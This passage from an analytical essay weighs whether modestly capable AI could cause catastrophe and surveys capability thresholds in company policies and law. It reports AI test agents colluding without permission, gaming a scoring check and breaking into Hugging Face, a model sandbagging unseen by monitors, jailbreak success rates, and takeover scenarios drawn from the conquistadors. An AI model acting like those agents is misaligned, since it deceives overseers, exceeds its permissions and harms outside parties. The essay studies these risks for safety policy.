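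Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence brings power as readily as many people assume. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that humans are powerful largely because they share discoveries and build on them over generations, and much less because individuals are clever. This is a good reply to people who fear one brilliant machine, but it is less reassuring about the AI copies Karnofsky describes, which might share discoveries much faster than people do.

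The copies would also have to cooperate. One objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. He answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs all cooperated against people, because the outcome depends on the total number and resources on each side. But ordinary people outnumber their rulers in every country and seldom overthrow them, partly because revolts are so hard to organise. Copies of one model might find it easier to organise because they probably have similar goals. Systems from rival companies would have less reason to take the same side.

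People could also switch off the computers the AIs run on. Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find a way to protect itself, for example with the help of human allies. He calls his account of how this might happen speculative. The argument is weak here because the copies would start out on machines their opponents own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

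In July 2026 a much smaller number of AI agents did cooperate without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Karnofsky had used Cotra's forecasts in his own argument.

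OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another, and over the following days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

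The investigators found some evidence that the number of agents mattered. The group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which would have been pointless for an agent working alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board.

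However, Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours. The message board probably had few members then. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to defeat a further check that they believed would catch them, but had not succeeded by the end of the period the investigators studied.

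As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents had inferred that it was on from a published paper about the test, and adding more agents didn't correct the mistake because they all made the same inference. The reviewers at Minab had a similar problem because they relied on a single database entry.

The attack is poor evidence that modest intelligence suffices to cause large-scale harm, because it seems to have required high capability. Individual agents made the main breakthroughs against Hugging Face, and hundreds of others then built on them. Large numbers help only if each agent is skilled enough to have some chance of success. With an independent 0.5% chance each, 700 agents would be about 97% likely to find a way in. These agents were far better at hacking than most people, and 700 office workers with the same access would presumably have failed.

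Nobody has published a comparison with fewer or weaker agents, so it isn't known how much the number of agents contributed. Persistence may have mattered as well as ability, since OpenAI describes the main model involved as highly persistent. The investigators didn't assess the extent of the security breach, but nothing published suggests that it amounted to large-scale harm.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Karnofsky also expects warning signs before any attempt to overthrow humanity, but doubts that people could rely on them, because revolutions also give some warning and still spread quickly. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the attack began, but according to OpenAI, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. People who noticed the agents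 could still interrupt them, but doing so once did not stop all their activity.

### The conquests of Cortés and Pizarro

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks a small AI force might be able to take over the world without being vastly superior to people. In an essay for AI Impacts, he supports this with three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | His own soldiers | What he conquered | What helped besides weapons |
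|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 in the final assault | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, a captive emperor, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, which was larger | A civil war, an epidemic, a captive emperor, local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, reinforcements from Portugal |

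Kokotajlo thinks weapons explain only part of the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suggests that the Spanish and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents hadn't. If so, an AI might need only a similar advantage over people to take power. It could also work through human followers, as Cortés worked through his allies. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

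The Spanish achievement looks smaller when their local allies are taken into account. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the force in the final attack on the Aztec capital, so one could almost describe the war as a revolt by the Aztecs' enemies with Spanish help. Kokotajlo reasonably regards winning such allies as the skill that mattered, but it was useful only because many people already wanted to fight the Aztecs. An AI would need a similar division to exploit, and it is not hard to imagine one in the modern world.

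The role of disease is more controversial. Critics argue that smallpox and other European diseases destroyed American societies and left their armies without leaders, so the invaders' skill contributed little to the result. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had captured the emperor but before the final siege. But in Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac some years before Pizarro's conquest began, and his sons then fought over the succession.

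Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and that disease did not help Albuquerque. If disease did matter in the Americas, he thinks it mainly created chaos the Spanish could exploit, so the lesson would be that a small force can win in chaotic times. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading more history has not changed his overall opinion. But Albuquerque is a less impressive precedent than the other two, since he set out to hold ports and didn't conquer the empires around them.

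Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. Some expeditions did fail disastrously. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Florida had no empire for him to seize, whereas Cortés and Pizarro each captured a ruler whom millions obeyed, and for a while governed through him. The hijackers and the Germanwings pilot likewise took control of something powerful that other people had built.

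There is no good reason to think the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so the conquests show that a force can take over an empire without an advantage in intelligence. They are weaker evidence about AI that is only as able as people, because the conquistadors had experience of conquest and an AI would have none. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might make up for this by being more intelligent. His argument therefore depends on AI having a small advantage over people, while Karnofsky's depends only on AIs being as able as people and enormously numerous.

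### Catastrophe without victory

An AI could cause a catastrophe without conquering anyone. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position of superiority that allows complete world domination, and notes that this may be much harder to reach than the ability to destroy. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes the lower standard of a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. His example is an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but kills hundreds of millions of people in the attempt. Some nuclear powers could already do that much damage, although none could rule the world.

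Most arguments that AI would need superhuman ability are about defeating humanity rather than causing large-scale harm. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that the capabilities needed for a catastrophe could appear anywhere between today's narrow AI and superintelligence.

An AI that expected to lose would have a reason to wait. Karnofsky supposes that hostile AIs would mostly behave well until they were confident of success. Sotala suggests that some might act sooner because they wanted only more freedom to act, or were trying to stop more powerful AIs from taking over. A less able AI might also overestimate its chances, as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo did. Modest intelligence could therefore make an AI more likely to attack prematurely, though the attack would be less likely to do much damage.

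In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which an extremely powerful AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI systems cause many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. These harms interact and gradually weaken governments, markets and people's trust in one another, until a fairly minor shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Nobody would need to attack humanity, and no single AI would need to be more than modestly intelligent, much as no single polluter has to be powerful in Bostrom's vulnerable world.

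Small harms don't necessarily add up to a large one, because societies also repair damage. Suppose that AI does an amount of new damage *a* each year, and that society repairs a share *r* of the existing damage each year. The damage then levels off at

a ÷ r

With 2 units of new damage a year and a repair rate of 20%, unrepaired damage never exceeds 10 units. If the repair rate falls to 5%, it levels off at 40. Steady harms are therefore catastrophic only if they are very large or if they reduce society's ability to repair them. Kasirzadeh believes they do reduce it, because AI weakens the institutions people would use to recover. This is plausible for some harms. For example, a government that nobody trusts will find it harder to correct false rumours. But a claim about an irreversible collapse depends on how much damage would be too much, which she doesn't estimate.

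Karnofsky is sceptical that harms like these could end civilisation. He points out that it has survived two world wars and huge changes in how people live without seeming to come close to collapse. That record is reassuring about sudden shocks, but it is weaker evidence about a slow loss of the ability to recover, which people might not notice until a shock came.

### Disruption and mass death

Autonomous AI of modest intelligence could probably cause large-scale disruption. Self-copying worms have already done so with no intelligence, and an AI that could adapt to defences might be harder to stop. But it would also be harder to copy, because the most capable AI models need expensive specialised hardware, whereas the Slammer worm was small enough to run on any computer with the right flaw. A smaller model could spread more widely but would be less able to adapt, so intelligence might give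 AI less of an advantage over worms than it first seems.

It is harder to show that such an AI could kill thousands or millions of people. If people had put it in charge of weapons or a service that many lives depend on, it might need very little ability to kill that many, and could do so by mistake. The number of deaths would then depend mostly on what it controlled and how quickly people could take back control.

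An AI without such access would have to get it or create its own means of killing. Karnofsky's copies could read everything that chemists and biologists have written, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work. Aum had people to do this, and its biological attacks still failed. Millions of expert-level copies might give better advice than Aum's leaders had. But they would depend on human helpers or robots to follow it, and either could make mistakes, reveal the plan or lack tacit knowledge.

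Autonomous AI of modest intelligence could cause mass death if it were in the right position, but nobody has shown that it could get into that position by itself. Running as many copies would help it search for an opportunity. High capability would also help, perhaps more, because it might let the AI notice why a plan was failing.

### Extinction

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" from AI to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Extinction is the stronger claim because it leaves no survivors who could rebuild.

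A team at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to find out how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team started from the hypothesis that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario, because people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed. It then examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, but not whether it would try.

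Vermeer's team concluded that even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. The team considered a deliberate pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but noted that the AI would also have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, though the team thought a deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet might. Vermeer stresses that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

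Killing nearly everyone is very different from killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people. An AI trying to cause extinction would then have to find the survivors, probably in the places hardest to reach.

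According to Scientific American, an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep working after society had collapsed, with nobody to maintain it.

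The last requirement is especially hard to meet for AI that is no more able than people. *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (Blake Richards and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point, listing some of the physical things that AI depends on, such as energy and raw materials. People now run the mines, factories and power stations that supply these. If an AI killed those people before it could do their work itself, it would soon stop working, perhaps before it had found the last human survivors.

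Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that extinction would be easy once people had permanently lost control. An AI in charge of the world could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and could take its time. The killings in Rwanda support part of this argument, since they show how many people ordinary killers with simple weapons can kill when the authorities back them. But those killers expected to survive and often to gain something, whereas people who realised that the AI meant to kill everyone would have little reason to obey it.

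This reply also assumes that the AI already rules the world permanently, and so has a decisive advantage. It doesn't explain how the AI gained that advantage, which is the step that modest intelligence makes most difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the AI would gain it through superhuman ability. Someone who thinks human-level ability is enough has to rely on the AIs' numbers, on a favourable chain of events like those that helped Cortés, or on people handing over control.

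People might well hand over a great deal of control to AI, because AI that can do most jobs would be profitable. Cold Takes predicts this, with AIs running much of the economy and perhaps operating robots and military aircraft. If hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI already ran the world's factories, power stations and armed forces, they might be able to cause human extinction without being cleverer than people, but that ability would come mostly from having been put in charge. Without such a handover, there is very little reason to think that AIs of modest intelligence could cause human extinction, even in enormous numbers.

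## How capability thresholds work in company policies and law

An AI system in charge of something dangerous may need little ability to do great harm, but the leading AI companies base their safety policies mainly on what a model can do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish descriptions of dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards for models that have them. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than ability. The European Union also has rules that depend on what people use an AI system for, and these apply to weak systems as well as strong ones.

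### From a feared harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with the harm the company wants to prevent. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. By that standard, neither the Daegu fire nor the Minab school strike would count. OpenAI then tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

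- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 because it didn't meet the conditions. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

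The company then decides how much ability would make the harm much more likely. In each area, OpenAI defines a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical level, at which it could create a new kind of danger. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. This threshold rests on the assumption that a capable model could enable people of modest ability to do great harm, which researchers try to test in uplift trials. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

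OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't become harder to meet as AI spreads. If it compared each model with the one before, ten models in a row could each raise a novice's chance of success by 10% without any of them looking alarming. Together they would have multiplied it by

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time in 2026, to the cybersecurity abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if either it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

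OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. If it needs more evidence, it uses slower methods such as expert assessments. It tests versions of the model that rarely refuse requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it.

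Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests by experts, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

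The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI described covered only a browser and an operating system, so someone had to judge whether Astra would do as well on other systems. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

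OpenAI had already begun to respond before it reached a firm conclusion. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced only that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Acting on a suspicion makes sense if a missed danger would cost much more than an unnecessary precaution. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, precautions are worth taking when

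p > cost of precautions ÷ cost of harm without them

Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is 50 times as bad as adding safeguards to a safe one. A company should then add safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous passes about 2%. If a test leaves a 10% chance of danger, that is a reason to add them, even though the model is probably safe.

Tests can also miss a capability if a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it when researchers instructed it to. That isn't evidence that Astra has ever done so on its own initiative, but it is getting harder to tell whether a system is really trying on a test.

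### The safeguards that followed

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, which began two days later. The safeguards are meant to stop both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI tested the defences against malicious users by trying to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, though, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once:

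1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts probably aren't independent. OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI tested whether the models would attack without permission. It gave them the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, and added decoy systems that a model could break into instead of doing its task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

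The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI itself defined the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

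Access matters in this process mostly after a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI can satisfy its safeguard requirements by showing that a model lacks the permissions it would need to do harm. A change in access can also prompt a new assessment, for example if OpenAI releases a model's weights, the numbers people need to run it on their own computers. But connecting a weak model to something dangerous doesn't move it up to High.

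### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous conversations. Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for ways around them. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had also built an automated system intended to find at least as many weaknesses as all those people combined.

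CB-2 has been harder to define and to test. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic once described it as the ability to help moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but replacing such specialists sounds like a higher threshold than helping a team that already has experts.

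Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1 and found that the assessment relied on labor-intensive tests. Such tests are hard to avoid because trying out a new weapon would be unethical and automated tests can cover only part of the work.

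Anthropic sometimes saves effort by comparing a model with a stronger one. For example, it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This works if the stronger model was below the threshold and the tests measure the relevant abilities.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Early-warning tests should alert the company before a model reaches a level. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion.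 Both companies knew their models had this ability to some degree, but they disagreed about whether to set a threshold for it.

| Company and area | Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | High | Help a novice create a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Critical | Help an expert create a new threat, or do all the work itself |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws |
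| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Critical | Attack well-protected systems in new ways without human guidance |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | CB-1 | Help with known weapons |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | CB-2 | Replace leading specialists in developing a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Critical capability level | Help people with low or medium resources enough to add severe harm |

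None of these levels measures general intelligence. A program that could find flaws in software but couldn't write a letter might be Critical in cybersecurity, and a model that could do most office work might be below every level in the table. The levels are harder to separate from general intelligence for AI research, which takes a wide range of abilities, and for loss of control. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, only a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects reaches the top tier for loss of control. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company called its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

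### Why companies use thresholds

OpenAI describes its thresholds as a way to tell "when the models get capable enough to meaningfully pose these risks". Neither it nor the other companies claim that capability is the same as risk. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work by people trying to fix security flaws. Such interruptions would be harder to justify for a model that could barely program. A threshold gives a company a reason to accept these drawbacks for one model and not another, and lets it prepare before anyone has been hurt. Critics dispute whether capability is the right thing to measure.

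Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on assessments of overall risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on whether its models might act against people's wishes, which concerns what they would do as well as what they can do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. At each stage, OpenAI checks whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so a model can fail these reviews even if OpenAI has already released a predecessor at the same level.

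### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers need a rule they can apply to many companies, including unwilling ones. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

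California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold and imposes similar duties, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

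These laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers must assess dangerous capabilities, and leave much of the detail to the developers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European and Californian requirements. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the company's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

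Computation is a useful proxy partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. For today's language models, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^25 and cross the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training the model, when its score on a hacking test is still unknown.

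More computation tends to produce a more capable model, as long as the developer uses it well. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26. But the number of operations doesn't show what a model is good at, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

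EU law partly addresses this problem. The Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and may consider its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. However, only training computation triggers the duties automatically.

Anthropic has proposed a draft US law with a different kind of threshold, under which a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A dangerous error by a weak system in a hospital or an army wouldn't qualify.

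### Rules that depend on use

The EU's rules on high-risk systems do cover some errors of that kind. They apply to AI used for certain purposes, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or public benefits, running critical infrastructure and assisting the police. A small statistical model that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a far more capable model that suggests recipes is not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, and design it so that people can oversee it.

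Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but a law that took effect in July postponed them. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

A system needs some ability to fall under these rules, though very little. The Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Knight Capital's trading program would probably have been exempt for that reason, and share trading also isn't one of the listed uses. The Act also exempts some systems that do only a narrow task within a listed use, such as sorting documents into categories.

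Some of the duties address the kind of failure that Bloomberg's sources described at Minab. The Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. It also sets requirements for data quality, and the error at Minab began with an outdated database entry. But the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so these duties would not have applied even if a European army had used software like Maven.

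The EU's lawmakers justified the exclusion by saying that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable way to regulate military force. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but it doesn't require software providers to keep records or test their data before a war starts. If a police force later used the same targeting software to find suspects, the Act would apply, even though the software was no more capable.

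## Whether the evidence counts against capability thresholds

Doctors judge a screening test by how many sick people it detects and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. A capability threshold for AI systems can fail in the same two ways, by missing a dangerous system or flagging a harmless one.

A capability threshold can be useful even if it flags many harmless AI models and misses some dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four of 200 models are dangerous, and that a threshold flags three of the four, along with 20 of the 196 harmless models. Of the 23 flagged models, 13% are dangerous, compared with 0.6% of the other 177, so a flagged model is about 23 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one.

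A record of disasters could make this threshold look much worse than it is. If safeguards work on the three dangerous models it marked, the only disaster will come from the fourth, which it missed. Someone who studied only disasters would see only unmarked models and might conclude that the threshold was useless. A hospital that judged early treatment only by counting deaths would make the same mistake, because it would leave out the patients whom the treatment had saved.

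### The cases reported so far

The last column of this table concerns the safeguards that companies apply above a threshold, such as blocking dangerous requests and watching for misuse.

| Case | Did a threshold mark the system? | Did serious harm follow? | Would the safeguards have acted on the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Myanmar, 2017 | No, AI companies had no such thresholds yet | Yes, but Facebook's share is unknown | No, they don't affect how a website ranks posts |
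| Extortion and other crimes using Claude, 2025 | Not for hacking | Yes for the victims, but not on a large scale | Partly, by detecting and refusing more requests |
| Theft from Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Not for hacking | Some agencies dispute the breach | Partly, since Claude objected at first and then complied |
| Firewall break-ins, 2026 | Unknown | No large-scale harm known | Partly, if the AI services had detected the misuse |
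| Minab school strike, 2026 | No known threshold applied | Yes, more than 150 deaths | No, the causes included an outdated database entry and poor checking |
| False report about a Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown, since nobody has named the chatbot | No, officials called off the boarding | No, the cause was a false answer that nobody checked |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Probably, as High in cybersecurity | A break-in, but no large-scale harm known | Probably, if OpenAI had used them during the test |
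| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes, as Critical in cybersecurity | No large-scale harm known | Nobody can tell what would have happened without them |

Only Minab and Myanmar involved more than a hundred deaths. No capability threshold had flagged either system, but thresholds were never meant to catch either harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates cases where a model succeeds at something people don't want from cases where it fails at something they do want. It recommends capability evaluations to guard against the first kind and making AI more trustworthy to guard against the second. A test for weapons skills isn't meant to detect an outdated database, so it hasn't failed if it misses one.

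The crimes are closer to what thresholds are for, because capable models did skilled work for criminals. Anthropic's thresholds at the time covered weapons and AI research but not hacking, which was arguably a gap, but the known damage was far smaller than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI's policy aims to prevent. There is no public case of an unmarked model causing harm of the type and size that the companies' thresholds target. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the thresholds work, because there is no public case of a marked model causing such harm either.

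A harm outside a threshold's purpose is little reason to fault the threshold, but it is a reason to fault a safety system that has no other protections. Similarly, a patient who has had only breast scans could still have another serious illness. Chin notes that risk management is less mature downstream of the leading models, where companies and armies put AI to work. Protection was missing at that stage in both the Minab and ship cases.

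The Hugging Face attack reveals a different weakness, because the threshold may have given the right warning but triggered protection too late. If OpenAI had marked the models as High, its policy required safeguards before release, but the attack happened during a test. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The essay's two writers, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, compare such incidents to test flights that push an aircraft to its limits to learn how it fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models that have reasonable safeguards. But test flights are supposed to avoid endangering outsiders, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

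### Harm follows access and use

Marcus and other critics argue that harm depends more on what people connect a system to, and how widely they use it, than on how capable it is. Some invented numbers illustrate this. System A makes a serious error in 1% of its consequential decisions and makes 10,000 such decisions a year. System B is more capable, with an error rate of 0.1%, but makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. The expected number of errors is the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate:

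A: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

B: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

The more capable system does ten times as much harm because people use it a hundred times as much. It would do less harm than the less capable system only if it made fewer than 100,000 decisions.

The example supports the critics' premise better than their conclusion. A rule that was stricter on more capable systems would put the extra burden on B, which does most of the harm. More capable systems may do more harm because people tend to give more work to a system that makes fewer mistakes, but this isn't guaranteed. If a company gave A the million decisions to save money, A would make 10,000 serious errors without triggering a threshold based only on dangerous abilities.

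Ignoring access can also make thresholds too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A capability may be less dangerous than it looks if malicious people can't get access to the model.

The best reply to the critics is that a developer can measure a model's ability before release but can only guess how people will use it. Use can also change quickly, for example when a customer connects a chatbot to a payment system. Even if use predicts harm better than ability does, the developer may learn how the model is being used only after the harm has started.

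### Unreliability is a danger too

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 descriptions of risks, collected from 74 earlier lists, into 24 categories. One category is AI "possessing dangerous capabilities", and another is "lack of capability or robustness", meaning systems that fail at important tasks. A rule based only on high capability could reduce the first risk without addressing the second.

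The repository doesn't include estimates of how likely or severe these risks are, but 272 experts estimated both for the same 24 categories in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A catastrophe was defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, ten times the White House's estimate of losses from NotPetya. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no new precautions, the highest of the five risks they considered most severe. With practical precautions, that chance fell to 12%. Even then, each of the 24 risks, including lack of capability, had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

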